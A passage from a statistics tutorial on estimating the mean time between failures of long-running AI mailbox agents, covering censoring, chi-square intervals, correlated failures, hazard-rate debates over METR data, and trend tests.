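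With many runs, a tester could also use **inverse probability of censoring weighting**, which Raghu and colleagues name as a method for informative stops. Suppose 40 agents show repeated login errors and the owner switches off 20 of them, chosen at random. If eight of the other 20 fail in the following week, each of those 20 counts twice, and the tester estimates that 16 of the 40 would have failed. In practice, owners don't choose at random, so the log has to include the signs they reacted to, such as slow responses. Weighting also can't work unless some agents with the same signs stayed in service. Doubly robust methods, also mentioned by Raghu and colleagues, combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, and can still give a good estimate if only one of the two is right. Both methods need far more than ten runs.

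If a supervising program stops a run, Bouke's rule is to treat the stop as a competing outcome. If such a program had stopped the 400-hour copy, the tester would report three failures and one protective stop, or one failure per 1,427 hours and one protective stop per 4,280 hours. The MTBF with the supervising program in place would then be 1,427 hours. That figure suits an owner who will keep using the program, but it may be much too optimistic for an owner who won't.

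### The budget runs out

Bouke accepts an exhausted budget as ordinary right-censoring only if the design fixes when the budget runs out, so that the stop doesn't depend on what happens during the run. A spending limit set in advance looks like an administrative stop, but it can fail this condition. A limit of 50,000 model calls is fixed if the tester measures exposure in model calls, but not if the tester uses calendar hours. A mailbox agent that keeps retrying a broken tool will reach 50,000 calls in fewer hours than one that is working smoothly, and it may also be closer to failing.

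Suppose the 500-hour and 600-hour copies stopped because they had used up their budgets. Treating them as censored gives an MTBF of 1,427 hours. If both were about to fail, counting them as failures would give a figure closer to the truth, 4,280/5, or 856 hours. The tester can narrow this range by checking how fast each copy used its budget over the run. Steady use suggests that the limit was too low, whereas a sudden increase near the end suggests that something had gone wrong.

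The tester would avoid the problem by setting the limit in calendar time and budgeting enough money for every copy to reach it. If that costs too much, the tester can measure exposure in model calls, but the result will no longer measure how many days the agent lasts. An owner who wouldn't pay for a larger budget in normal use could also decide before the test to count overspending as a failure.

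Readers of published results often cannot tell these cases apart. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. Counting both as failures has the same effect as the 428-hour calculation, which counted working agents as failed.

### The provider upgrades the model

An upgrade ends observation of the old agent, even if the service never pauses. Suppose the provider replaced the model 200 hours before the analysis date, after all three failures had occurred. The youngest copy started on the new model, and the other six switched to it partway through their runs.

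| Model version | Exposure | Failures | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,880 hours | 3 | 960 hours |
| New | 1,400 hours | 0 | No estimate yet |
| Both combined | 4,280 hours | 3 | 1,427 hours |

A mean time between unrecoverable errors that combines data from before and after a model upgrade doesn't accurately describe either version. It overstates the old model's reliability and could overstate or understate the new one's. Censoring each old run at the upgrade, then starting a new count, avoids this.

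The new model's record of no failures in 1,400 hours is weak evidence of an improvement. Assuming a constant hazard, a model with the old failure rate of one per 960 hours would have about a 23% chance of matching it (exp(−1,400/960)).

Censoring a run at an upgrade does not bias the estimate if the provider chose the date for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. If an owner upgrades an agent because it has started to perform worse, the censoring is informative, and the owner should treat it like switching off an agent that appears to be failing.

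### Logging began after the agent started

The six copies that switched models also illustrate **delayed entry**, which occurs when observation begins partway through a run. The new model took over one of these copies at hour 60 and two at hour 520, so its record contains little evidence about how it performs when it starts with an empty file of notes.

A more common cause is that the owner starts keeping logs only after the agents have been working for a while. Suppose the two 720-hour copies had already run for 300 hours when logging began. Only the 420 hours after that count for each copy, even though the owner knows when it started. If either had failed at hour 100, it wouldn't have been there to log. Counting the first 300 hours would therefore include early hours only for agents that had survived them, which makes the MTBF too high.

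Each of these copies should therefore contribute only the 420 hours after logging began. This reduces the total exposure to 3,680 hours and the MTBF to 1,227 hours. In the Kaplan–Meier calculation, the two copies join the others at hour 300, so only eight copies are at risk at the first failure. The curve falls to 7/8, or 0.88, at that failure, then to 0.75 and 0.60 at the next two.

If nobody knows when the agents started, their 420 logged hours can still count towards the MTBF, provided that the hazard is constant. They can't count towards the Kaplan–Meier curve, which requires each agent's age. Anthropic faced a more severe version of this problem. Its sample of nearly a million tool calls included a group of agents that monitored email and alerted people to urgent business messages, much like the mailbox agent. But Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it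 couldn't tell from the sample when those agents had started or how long they lasted.

### A failure comes to light at the next check

Failures that nobody notices immediately are **interval-censored**, meaning that the tester knows only that they happened between two checks.

Suppose the tester checks each mailbox copy once a week, at ages of 168, 336, 504 and 672 hours. The tester finds the failures that occurred at 120, 310 and 450 hours at the 168-, 336- and 504-hour checks. As with weekly planted events, recording the failures at the times of these checks would overestimate the MTBF, giving 1,469 hours (4,408/3).

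Testers can easily overlook silent failures in copies that seem to be running. A copy that passed its last check at hour 672 could have failed at hour 700, so a tester who censors it at hour 720 assumes 48 hours of correct work that nobody verified. Censoring it at hour 672, when it last passed a check, is safer.

With equally spaced checks and a constant hazard, the tester can avoid guessing the failure times by counting checks. The ten copies passed 20 weekly checks and failed three, so the estimated chance of getting through a week is 20/23, or about 87%. With a constant hazard, that chance equals exp(−168/MTBF), which gives:

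MTBF = 168 / ln(23/20) ≈ 1,202 hours

This estimate is lower than 1,427 hours mainly because it leaves out the 544 hours that the running copies worked after their last checks. A final check of all seven copies on the analysis date would add those hours back and raise the estimate to about 1,384 hours. When checks are unevenly spaced, the tester can find the survival function *S* that makes the observed results most likely, using *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*) as the probability that a run fails between checks at times *a* and *b*.

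## Calculating the estimate and its margin of error

The ten-copy test, with three failures in 4,280 hours, gave an MTBF of about 1,427 hours. With so few failures, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 7,000 hours. The formulas for this range assume a constant hazard rate, which the tester needs to check separately.

### Why the estimate is total time divided by failures

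Let *λ* be the constant hazard rate, so that the MTBF is 1/*λ*. A copy that fails at time *t* must survive until *t* and then fail, which has probability density *λ* exp(−*λt*). For a copy still working at time *t*, the tester knows only that it survived, which has probability exp(−*λt*).

If the copies are independent, multiplying these terms together gives the **likelihood**, which measures how probable the results are for each possible value of *λ*. With *r* failures and a total exposure of *T*, it is:

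*L*(*λ*) = *λ*^*r* exp(−*λT*)

Every copy adds its hours to *T*, but only failed copies contribute a factor of *λ*. Right-censored runs therefore affect the estimate only through their hours.

The data best support the value of *λ* that maximizes the likelihood. The logarithm of the likelihood is *r* ln *λ* − *λT*, and its slope, *r*/*λ* − *T*, is zero when *λ* = *r*/*T*. The estimated MTBF is therefore *T*/*r*. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of its engineering handbook, gives the same formula for censored and complete data, and for systems with or without repair.

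In the ten-copy test, counting the copies that were still running as failures gave an average of 428 hours. The actual results are about 30 times more likely if the MTBF is 1,427 hours than if it is 428.

The formula still holds when a failed agent is restarted because, with a constant hazard, an agent's risk doesn't depend on how long it has been running. Suppose a tester runs one copy for 4,280 hours and restarts it after each of three failures. Each completed interval contributes *λ* exp(−*λt*) and the unfinished one contributes exp(−*λt*), so the likelihood is the same as for the ten copies.

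The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe two assumptions about repairs to military equipment. One is that a repair leaves the system "as good as new", and the other is that it fixes one part and leaves the rest "as bad as old". Restarting a mailbox agent with an empty notes file is closer to the first, and restarting it with all its old notes is closer to the second. The distinction doesn't matter if the hazard is constant.

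With few failures, *T*/*r* also tends to be too high. Suppose many testers each run the same agent for long enough to expect three failures. Some will see one failure and report three times the true MTBF, while others will see six and report half of it. Their estimates will average about 30% above the true MTBF, even leaving out the tests with no failures. The failure rate, *r*/*T*, doesn't have this bias when the exposure is fixed, so anyone combining several small tests should add up the hours and the failures instead of averaging the MTBFs.

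### The chi-square interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true MTBF in about 95% of repeated tests. For a constant hazard, its limits are:

Lower limit = 2*T* / *χ*²(0.975; 2*r* + 2)

Upper limit = 2*T* / *χ*²(0.025; 2*r*)

Here *χ*²(*p*; *d*) is the value below which a chi-square variable with *d* degrees of freedom falls with probability *p*. Spreadsheets and statistical software can calculate it, but some functions take the probability above the value instead of below it.

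For three failures in 4,280 hours, the lower limit is 8,560/17.53, or about 488 hours, and the upper limit is 8,560/1.237, or about 6,918 hours. The number of failures in a fixed exposure follows a Poisson distribution, so an agent with an MTBF of 488 hours would average 8.8 failures in 4,280 hours and have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. An agent with an MTBF of 6,918 hours would average 0.6 failures and have a 2.5% chance of three or more.

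NIST notes that these limits are exact when the test runs for a fixed time and the tester repairs or replaces whatever fails. They are approximate for the ten-copy test because the tester didn't restart the failed copies.

Multiplying both limits by ln 2 gives an interval for the median. The estimated median is about 989 hours, which is longer than any copy has run, and its interval is 338 to 4,795 hours. This interval covers only the effect of chance on the number of failures, not the risk that the hazard changes at ages no copy reached.

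The interval narrows as failures accumulate. The next table gives 95% limits for tests that all produce an estimated MTBF of 1,000 hours.

| Failures | Exposure | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 180 hours | 39,498 hours |
| 3 | 3,000 hours | 342 hours | 4,849 hours |
| 10 | 10,000 hours | 544 hours | 2,085 hours |
| 30 | 30,000 hours | 701 hours | 1,482 hours |
| 100 | 100,000 hours | 822 hours | 1,229 hours |

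The width of the interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures, so halving the width takes about four times as many failures. In NIST's example, a test in which five of ten units fail is more informative than one in which two of 1,000 fail. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, observing ten failures in thirty days would take about 14 copies of the agent, and observing a hundred would take about 139.

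An owner deciding whether to trust an agent usually cares only about the lower limit. A one-sided 95% lower limit puts the entire 5% risk of error on that side, so it uses *χ*²(0.95; 2*r* + 2). For the ten-copy test, the one-sided limit is about 552 hours, compared with 488 for the two-sided interval.

### Tests with no failures

If no copy fails, the tester can't estimate the MTBF, because that would mean dividing by zero, and can't calculate an upper limit either. The tester can still calculate a lower limit. The chance of no failures in *T* hours of exposure is exp(−*T*/MTBF), which equals 5% when the MTBF is *T*/2.996. The one-sided 95% lower limit is therefore about a third of the exposure.

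In the earlier example, the new model version had worked for 1,400 hours without a failure. The 95% lower limit on its MTBF is about 467 hours, so it could still be less reliable than the old version, whose estimated MTBF was 960 hours. A tester who looks up this limit in NIST's tables should use the table for two-sided 90% intervals. In the table for 95% intervals, the row for zero failures gives a 97.5% lower limit, which would be 380 hours here.

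Results from the old version can help if the tester assumes that the two versions are similar. NIST describes a Bayesian method that adds the failures and hours from an earlier test to those from the new one. A tester who doesn't fully trust the earlier data can count it at half weight, so the old version's three failures in 2,880 hours become 1.5 failures in 1,440 hours. Adding the new version's 1,400 hours without a failure gives 1.5 failures in 2,840 hours, and a 95% probability that the MTBF is above about 727 hours. This is higher than the 467 hours from the new test alone, but the increase depends on assuming that the upgrade did not make the agent much worse, which may be what the owner wants to find out.

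### Hours needed to show an MTBF of 1,000 hours

An owner planning a test might require evidence, at 95% confidence, that the MTBF is at least 1,000 hours. The necessary exposure in hours is 1,000 × *χ*²(0.95; 2*r* + 2)/2, where *r* is the largest number of failures the owner will accept. The last column of the table shows the chance that an agent with a true MTBF of 3,000 hours would pass.

| Failures allowed | Exposure needed | Chance of passing with an MTBF of 3,000 hours |
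|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 hours | 37% |
| 1 | 4,744 hours | 53% |
| 2 | 6,296 hours | 65% |
| 3 | 7,754 hours | 74% |
| 5 | 10,513 hours | 86% |

The times are proportional to the target, so showing an MTBF of 2,000 hours would take twice as long.

The test that allows no failures is the shortest, since five copies of the agent could finish it in 25 days. However, it has about a 63% chance of rejecting an agent three times as reliable as the owner requires. NIST recommends increasing the number of allowed failures until the test would become unacceptably long.

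The ten-copy test would not meet the owner's requirement. Its MTBF estimate of 1,427 hours is above 1,000, but with three failures the test would have needed 7,754 hours of operation, and it had only 4,280. An agent with an MTBF of exactly 1,000 hours would have about a 38% chance of failing three times or fewer in 4,280 hours.

The tester has to choose the exposure and the number of allowed failures in advance. An agent with an MTBF of exactly 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. If a developer ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%.

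### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents work the same number of hours, and the first fails three times and the second nine times. The second agent's estimated MTBF is a third of the first's, but chance could account for the difference.

The usual method is a **conditional test**, which takes the total of 12 failures as given. If the agents were equally reliable, each failure would be equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. The chance of three or fewer heads in 12 tosses is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives a *p*-value of about 0.15. This is above the common threshold of 0.05, so a threefold difference based on 12 failures is not statistically significant.

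A confidence interval for the ratio of the second agent's failure rate to the first's is more informative. The same coin-toss reasoning gives a 95% interval from 0.75 to 17, so the second agent might be slightly more reliable than the first or much less reliable.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, found that the conditional test is too strict, because it gives false alarms less often than its stated rate. Their alternative, the E-test, divides the difference between the two rates by its estimated standard error, then calculates how often two agents with the same rate would produce a difference at least this large. For two failures against six, it gives a *p*-value of 0.175, compared with 0.289 for the conditional test. For three against nine, the E-test gives about 0.09, which is stronger evidence of a difference but still above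 0.05.

If the failures continued in the same proportion, five against 15 would be enough, with a *p*-value of 0.04 on the conditional test. But a tester can't count on getting those numbers. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson calculated the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference with a one-sided test. Their results imply an average of about seven failures against 21 for the conditional test, and six against 18 for the E-test. If the better agent has an MTBF of 1,000 hours, each agent would need to run for about 6,000 to 7,000 hours.

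When the exposures differ, the chance that a given failure came from the first agent is that agent's share of the total exposure, assuming the two agents are equally reliable. The *poisson.test* function in R, a free statistics program, can do this calculation, and R Documentation's *poisson.test* explains that the exposure can be "time on test". In the upgrade example, the old version had 2,880 of the 4,280 hours and all three failures. If the versions were equally reliable, the chance of this would be (2,880/4,280)³, or about 30%. The earlier figure of 23% was calculated as if the old version's failure rate were known, but that rate was an estimate from three failures.

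### Agents that fail together

The formulas above assume that failures are independent, so they overstate how much the tester has learned when one cause produces several failures. Besides a changed login page, such a cause could be an outage at the company that runs the model, which could stop every copy of an agent at once. Copies with the same instructions might also all misread the same unusual message.

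Using different models would prevent some shared failures, but perhaps not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size, and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. For two closely related models from Meta, the agreement rate on one set of benchmarks was 97%.

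*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this similarity is probably unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Neither study tested agents that run for weeks, so the evidence is a reason to be cautious about assuming that monitoring agents fail independently, but it doesn't show how often they fail together.

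Suppose a tester runs 20 copies for thirty days and restarts any that fail. The copies work for about 14,400 hours in total and fail 20 times, which gives an MTBF of 720 hours and a chi-square interval of 466 to 1,179 hours. Eight of the failures have separate causes, but the other 12 happen when the login page changes. If the page had stayed the same, there would have been eight failures and an MTBF of 1,800 hours, far outside the interval.

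One remedy is to count **incidents**, meaning events that cause one or more failures. The test had nine incidents in thirty days, so the owner of all 20 copies had to deal with a new problem about every 80 hours. This is useful for planning repairs, but it depends on the number of copies. It is often clearer to separate the two kinds of incident:

| Type of incident | Number | Exposure | Mean time between incidents | 95% interval |
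|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects one copy | 8 | 14,400 hours of operation | 1,800 hours | 914 to 4,169 hours |
| Affects many copies | 1 | 720 hours of calendar time | 720 hours | 129 to 28,438 hours |

The exposure for shared incidents is calendar time, because the login page would have changed once whether the tester was running one copy or 200. The test provides almost no information about how often such changes happen, since the interval for the mean time between them runs from about five days to more than three years.

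If the owner wants one MTBF that includes both kinds of incident, the tester can widen its interval by **resampling**. A computer simulates thousands of versions of the test. In each version, it draws the number of times each of the nine incidents happens (zero, one or more) from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. It then calculates the MTBF for each version, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is about 300 to 3,600 hours in this example.

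Resampling by copy is better when failures are concentrated in particular copies, for example because one copy has a misleading note that survives every restart. The computer draws 20 copies at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each copy's hours and failures together. This method would not help with the login page, because most of the imaginary tests would still include around 12 affected copies.

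Another option is an **overdispersed count model**, which allows the number of failures to vary more than in a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean. Suppose the failures in ten successive three-day periods are 1, 0, 1, 1, 13, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is about 15.3, or 7.7 times as large. The simplest version of the model multiplies the standard error of the failure rate by the square root of 7.7, about 2.8. Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the interval for the mean time between failures is then roughly 210 to 2,400 hours. A common alternative is a negative binomial model, in which the failure rate itself varies from one period to the next.

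The last two intervals differ because both depend heavily on a single login change, and neither method can be used to estimate how large or frequent other shared incidents might be. Running more copies during the same month wouldn't help much. The tester would need to run a longer test or find the mail provider's records of past changes and outages.

Shared incidents can also distort a comparison between two agents. If six of the second agent's nine failures came from one outage, it had four separate incidents to the first agent's three, which is no evidence of a difference. Running both agents over the same dates, with the same mail provider, gives each the same chance of being affected by an outage. If an outage then stops only one of them, that is some evidence of how well each copes with outages, though from only one incident.

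## Checking whether the failure rate stays constant

MTBF, calculated as total operating time divided by the number of failures, is an average over the ages at which the tester observed the agent. Those ages don't matter if the failure rate is constant, but if it changes as the agent ages, a short test and a long period of service can give very different MTBFs for the same agent.

The Weibull agent with a rising hazard had a true mean of 106 hours, and the one with a falling hazard had a true mean of 416 hours. If a tester ran many copies of each for one day, the expected MTBF would be about 605 hours for the rising-hazard agent and 67 hours for the falling-hazard agent. The test would rank them in the wrong order, and running more one-day copies would only make the tester more confident in that ranking.

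### Why the rate may rise or fall

A mailbox agent may become riskier as old messages fill its context or misleading entries build up in its notes. Its surroundings may also change, for example when the mail provider redesigns its login page. On the other hand, copies with a wrong setting or ambiguous instructions often fail in their first few days, so the remaining copies are mostly ones the owner set up properly.

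These causes depend on different clocks, and a restart doesn't reset all of them.

| Cause | What the risk depends on | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating context | Time since the last restart | Removes the extra risk |
| Misleading notes | Time since the notes were last empty | Helps only if it clears the notes |
| Changing environment | Calendar date | Usually none |
| Faulty set-up | Time since the set-up | May bring the early failures back |

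If copies that started on different dates all begin to fail more often in the same week, the cause is probably outside the agent.

The simplest way to check whether the failure rate changes during a run is to calculate a separate MTBF for each range of ages. In the ten-copy test, the copies worked a combined 2,680 hours before age 300 hours and failed once, then worked another 1,600 hours and failed twice. The MTBF is 2,680 hours for the younger ages and 800 for the older ones, but three failures are too few to show whether the rate changed. With a constant hazard, at least two of the three would come after 300 hours about 31% of the time.

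A tester who has observed more failures can estimate a hazard for each day. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimated one for each step of its 20-step episodes, using a logistic regression with one row of data per agent per step. For mailbox agents, each row would cover one copy on one day and record whether it failed. A right-censored copy would add no rows after its last observed day. The regression doesn't assume a constant rate, and it can include the model or the type of mailbox, but it needs failures spread over many days.

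Separating the causes of failure can also help, because a steady rate of expired logins could hide a rising rate of failures caused by bad notes. NIST recommends modeling each failure mode on its own and treating failures from the other modes as censored. This method assumes that the modes are independent.

### How a mixture of agents creates a false decline

The hazard of a group can fall even if no agent in it becomes more reliable. Suppose half of a large group of mailbox agents have an MTBF of 100 hours and half have an MTBF of 1,000 hours, all with constant hazards. Suppose also that the owner doesn't restart any that fail.

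| Time since the start | Share still working | Share of those with the 100-hour MTBF | Hazard of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 50% | 0.0055 per hour |
| 100 hours | 64% | 29% | 0.0036 per hour |
| 200 hours | 48% | 14% | 0.0023 per hour |
| 500 hours | 31% | 1% | 0.0011 per hour |

The less reliable agents fail sooner, so more reliable agents make up a growing share of the survivors. The group's failure rate therefore falls by more than half in 200 hours, even though each agent's own rate stays constant.

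An owner who mistakenly thinks that agents become safer with experience might expect a 100-hour agent to improve if left alone. Neither waiting nor restarting it would help, because its set-up would be the same. The owner should find out what the unreliable half have in common, such as an older version of the instructions.

Agents with identical set-ups can also fail at different rates if some happen to adopt a bad habit at the start of a run. Restarting an agent gives it another chance to avoid the habit. A tester can distinguish these chance differences from differences between set-ups by running each set-up several times. If the same set-ups keep failing early, the difference comes from the set-up and not from chance.

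Mixing also affects the MTBF. Running every agent once until it fails gives the simple average of 550 hours, while an owner who restarts them after each failure would see 182 hours. The renewal theorem therefore applies to each set-up separately, but not to the whole group treated as one agent.

### The dispute over time-horizon data

Most of the published debate about agents' hazard rates uses METR's time-horizon data. In 2025, Ord proposed explaining the data by a constant hazard rate for each minute a task would take a human, which implies that doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. This would make sense if a long task consisted of many small steps and failing any of them ruined the whole task.

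A constant hazard implies that the 80% time horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success rates didn't fit as well. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might combine people of different ability. He also warned in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could make an agent's hazard appear to fall.

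In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao, Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. If the curve describes what happens during a task, a shape parameter below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on.

The next month, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one because it has an extra parameter, but he was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He noted that the shape parameters clustered around 0.6 and had changed little as models improved. Progress had come from a lower hazard at every task length.

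Whether the failure rate is constant matters most when the required reliability is very high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes, while a Weibull distribution with shape 0.6 implies about 31 seconds. On long tasks, the Weibull distribution implies better performance, with a 35% chance of completing a twenty-hour task instead of 25%.

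Ord was still unsure which curve to use. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon was about 20 times as long. He preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain."

#### Why the curves can't settle it

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao published a proof that such curves can't be used to determine how the hazard changes within a task. The proof relies on the same effect as the mixture of mailbox agents, with easy and difficult tasks in place of reliable and unreliable agents. If all tasks share one Weibull shape and differ only in how risky they are, a shape of 0.6 across tasks shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6, so it could also be 1 or 2. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

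Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. Suppose every task has a constant hazard. Two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally risky two-hour task, so the chance that both succeed should equal the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard changes within a task with Weibull shape *k*, the total risk is proportional to *t*^*k*. Doubling the risk then has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times as long:

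P(both runs succeed at length *t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

Here *S* is the single-run success rate at each length. The matching tasks are only 1.41 times as long when the hazard rises with *k* = 2, and four times as long when it falls with *k* = 0.5, so the tester can estimate *k* from the distance between the two curves.

Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, covering 33 models in an older release and 20 in a newer one. A falling hazard would make 1/*k* greater than 1, but no model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so there was no clear evidence of one. The intervals for all five leading models in the older release were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. For example, GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54).

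The newer data gave weaker results. Only five of the ten leading models had enough runs from separate batches for the most careful version of the analysis, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks whose human times came from actual attempts, none of the ten models had an interval below 1.

The results also depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

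- Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is taken into account.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks.
- A one-hour task must carry the same risk as the first hour of a longer task.

If a shared infrastructure problem made two runs fail together, the hazard could appear to rise even if it was constant. Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce this effect, but that would not rule out a cause that affected several batches. Tasks may also become difficult for agents faster than they become time-consuming for people. Zhao concludes that researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

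The proof is a good reason to reject the claim that time-horizon curves show falling hazards. The evidence for rising hazards is more tentative. Neither result concerns a monitoring agent's operating hours, because both measure time in minutes of human work.

### An experiment with tasks of different lengths

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested nine models on synthetic tasks whose length the researcher could control. In three kinds of task, the model had to keep account balances, track a variable or apply a series of edits to some text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link and reveal the next. The tasks had between two and 32 steps, and a program checked every answer. The analysis covered 10,664 runs.

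A constant chance of success per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped more suddenly. However, the study concludes that the hazard rises during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

This fall in accuracy doesn't show that the hazard rises, because the models rarely recovered from errors. Suppose an agent has a constant 5% chance of making its first error at each step, and every later step is wrong too. Its average accuracy will fall from about 76% over the first ten steps to 27% over steps 21 to 30. To measure the hazard, the tester should count only runs with no previous error and calculate what fraction go wrong at the next step.

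The hidden-chain task provides better evidence. The table shows success rates for the three models that did best at eight steps. The last column gives the 16-step rate expected from the eight-step rate if the hazard were constant.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
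| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |

All three did worse than predicted, which fits a rising hazard. But each percentage appears to come from only about 15 runs, and not every model followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of four-step tasks and 33% of 16-step tasks, which no hazard of this kind could explain.

The study also tested whether long contexts caused the decline. In one version of the first three kinds of task, the model kept only a summary of its state and the most recent messages. Its performance fell faster with the number of steps than when it kept the entire history. Putting all the steps in a single message barely changed the rate of decline. These results are evidence against assuming that a shorter context will make an agent more reliable. An owner who trims a mailbox agent's history every day might remove information that the agent needs.

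Some of the study's projections don't follow from its stated formula. It gives an average success rate of 61% per step and predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The projection may average separate curves for models and tasks of very different reliability, in which case the discrepancy would be another effect of mixing.

Steps in these tasks also differ from hours of monitoring because each step depends on the one before, so a single error usually ruins the result. A mailbox agent can misread one message and still handle the next correctly, unless the mistake enters its notes. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards. The study is a good reason to test monitoring agents for a rising hazard, but it doesn't show how quickly the hazard rises over weeks. The ReLiveGym run in which the agent slept for three weeks after a good first week shows that late failures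 happen, but a single run can't establish a rate.

### Testing for a trend across restarts

Failures may come closer together across restarts even if the hazard is constant within each run. Suppose an owner watches a mailbox agent for 1,000 operating hours and restarts it after failures at 500, 650, 780, 860, 930 and 980 hours. The overall MTBF is 1,000/6, or about 167 hours. But four of the failures happened in the last 250 hours, so the MTBF for that period is about 63 hours. An owner who planned for one failure a week would by then need to step in almost three times as often as planned.

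The **Laplace trend test** measures how likely such a pattern would be with a constant rate. In that case, each failure would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the watch, and the average failure time would be close to the midpoint. For *n* failures at times *t*ᵢ in a watch of length *T*, the test statistic is:

*U* = (Σ*t*ᵢ − *nT*/2) / (*T*√(*n*/12))

The six times add up to 4,700 hours, compared with the 3,000 expected from a constant rate. The statistic is 1,700/707, or about 2.4. A value near zero suggests no trend, a positive value suggests that failures are becoming more frequent, and a negative value suggests that they are becoming less so. If the rate were constant, a value at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time.

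This calculation assumes that the observation period ends at a time chosen in advance. If the owner instead stops observing at the sixth failure, the test should use that failure's time as *T* and include only the first five failure times in the sum. The owner should also choose the period before looking at the failures, because picking a stretch in which they seem to become more frequent would make a trend appear more certain than it is.

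Another common check is the **military handbook test**. It calculates 2Σ ln(*T*/*t*ᵢ), which follows a chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom if the rate is constant. For the six failures the result is 3.23, with a *p*-value of about 0.013, which agrees with the Laplace test. The help page for the R function *trend_test* recommends the military handbook test for detecting a trend that follows a power of time, and the Laplace test for an exponential one.

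When testing several agents, the tester needs to avoid mistaking a mixture of different failure rates for a trend. The lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (Lindqvist, 2014) describe a pooled version of the military handbook test that allows each system to have its own constant rate. It calculates the sum for each system over that system's own observation period and then adds the results. In Lindqvist's example, three systems have six failures between them and the *p*-value is 0.58, so there is no evidence of a trend. If the agents in the mixture of 100-hour and 1,000-hour agents were restarted after each failure, this test would compare each agent's later failures with its own earlier ones.

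#### What a trend test can miss

Both tests assume that failures follow a Poisson process when there is no trend, which requires a constant hazard within each run. If the gaps between failures vary more than this implies, the Laplace test can indicate a trend where there is none. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing the Laplace statistic by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean. In the example, that ratio is about 1.04 and the corrected statistic is 2.3, so the conclusion stays the same.

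A tester who fits a Weibull curve without first running the trend test could miss that the agent is failing more often. The gaps between the six failures were 500, 150, 130, 80, 70 and 50 hours. A Weibull fit ignores their order, so it would give the same result if the order were reversed and the agent had been improving. Bohoris (1996), in *Trend testing in reliability engineering*, warns that the common practice of fitting lifetime distributions to maintenance data is sometimes invalid and recommends the Laplace test as a check.

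If a test finds no significant trend, Minitab's *What is a trend test?* recommends the constant-rate model because it is simpler. This is a sensible starting point, but the lack of a significant trend doesn't mean the rate is constant. If an agent's failure rate doubled halfway through a watch, the Laplace test would need about 90 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Six failures were enough in the example only because the rate rose so sharply.

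The failure rate can also fall and then rise, for example if faulty set-ups fail early and bad notes cause failures later. The two changes could cancel out in the Laplace test. Minitab also offers an Anderson–Darling test, which is better at detecting this pattern.

### Describing a changing rate

The **mean cumulative function** (MCF) is the average number of failures per agent by time *t*, with each agent restarted after a failure. Its graph is a straight line if the failure rate is constant and steepens if the rate rises. The tester can use the MCF without assuming a particular distribution.

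Suppose an owner runs three mailbox agents. Agent A fails at 200 and 700 hours, Agent B at 400 hours and Agent C at 900 hours. The owner watches A and C for 1,000 hours but stops watching B at 600.

| Time of failure | Agents under observation | Added to the MCF | MCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
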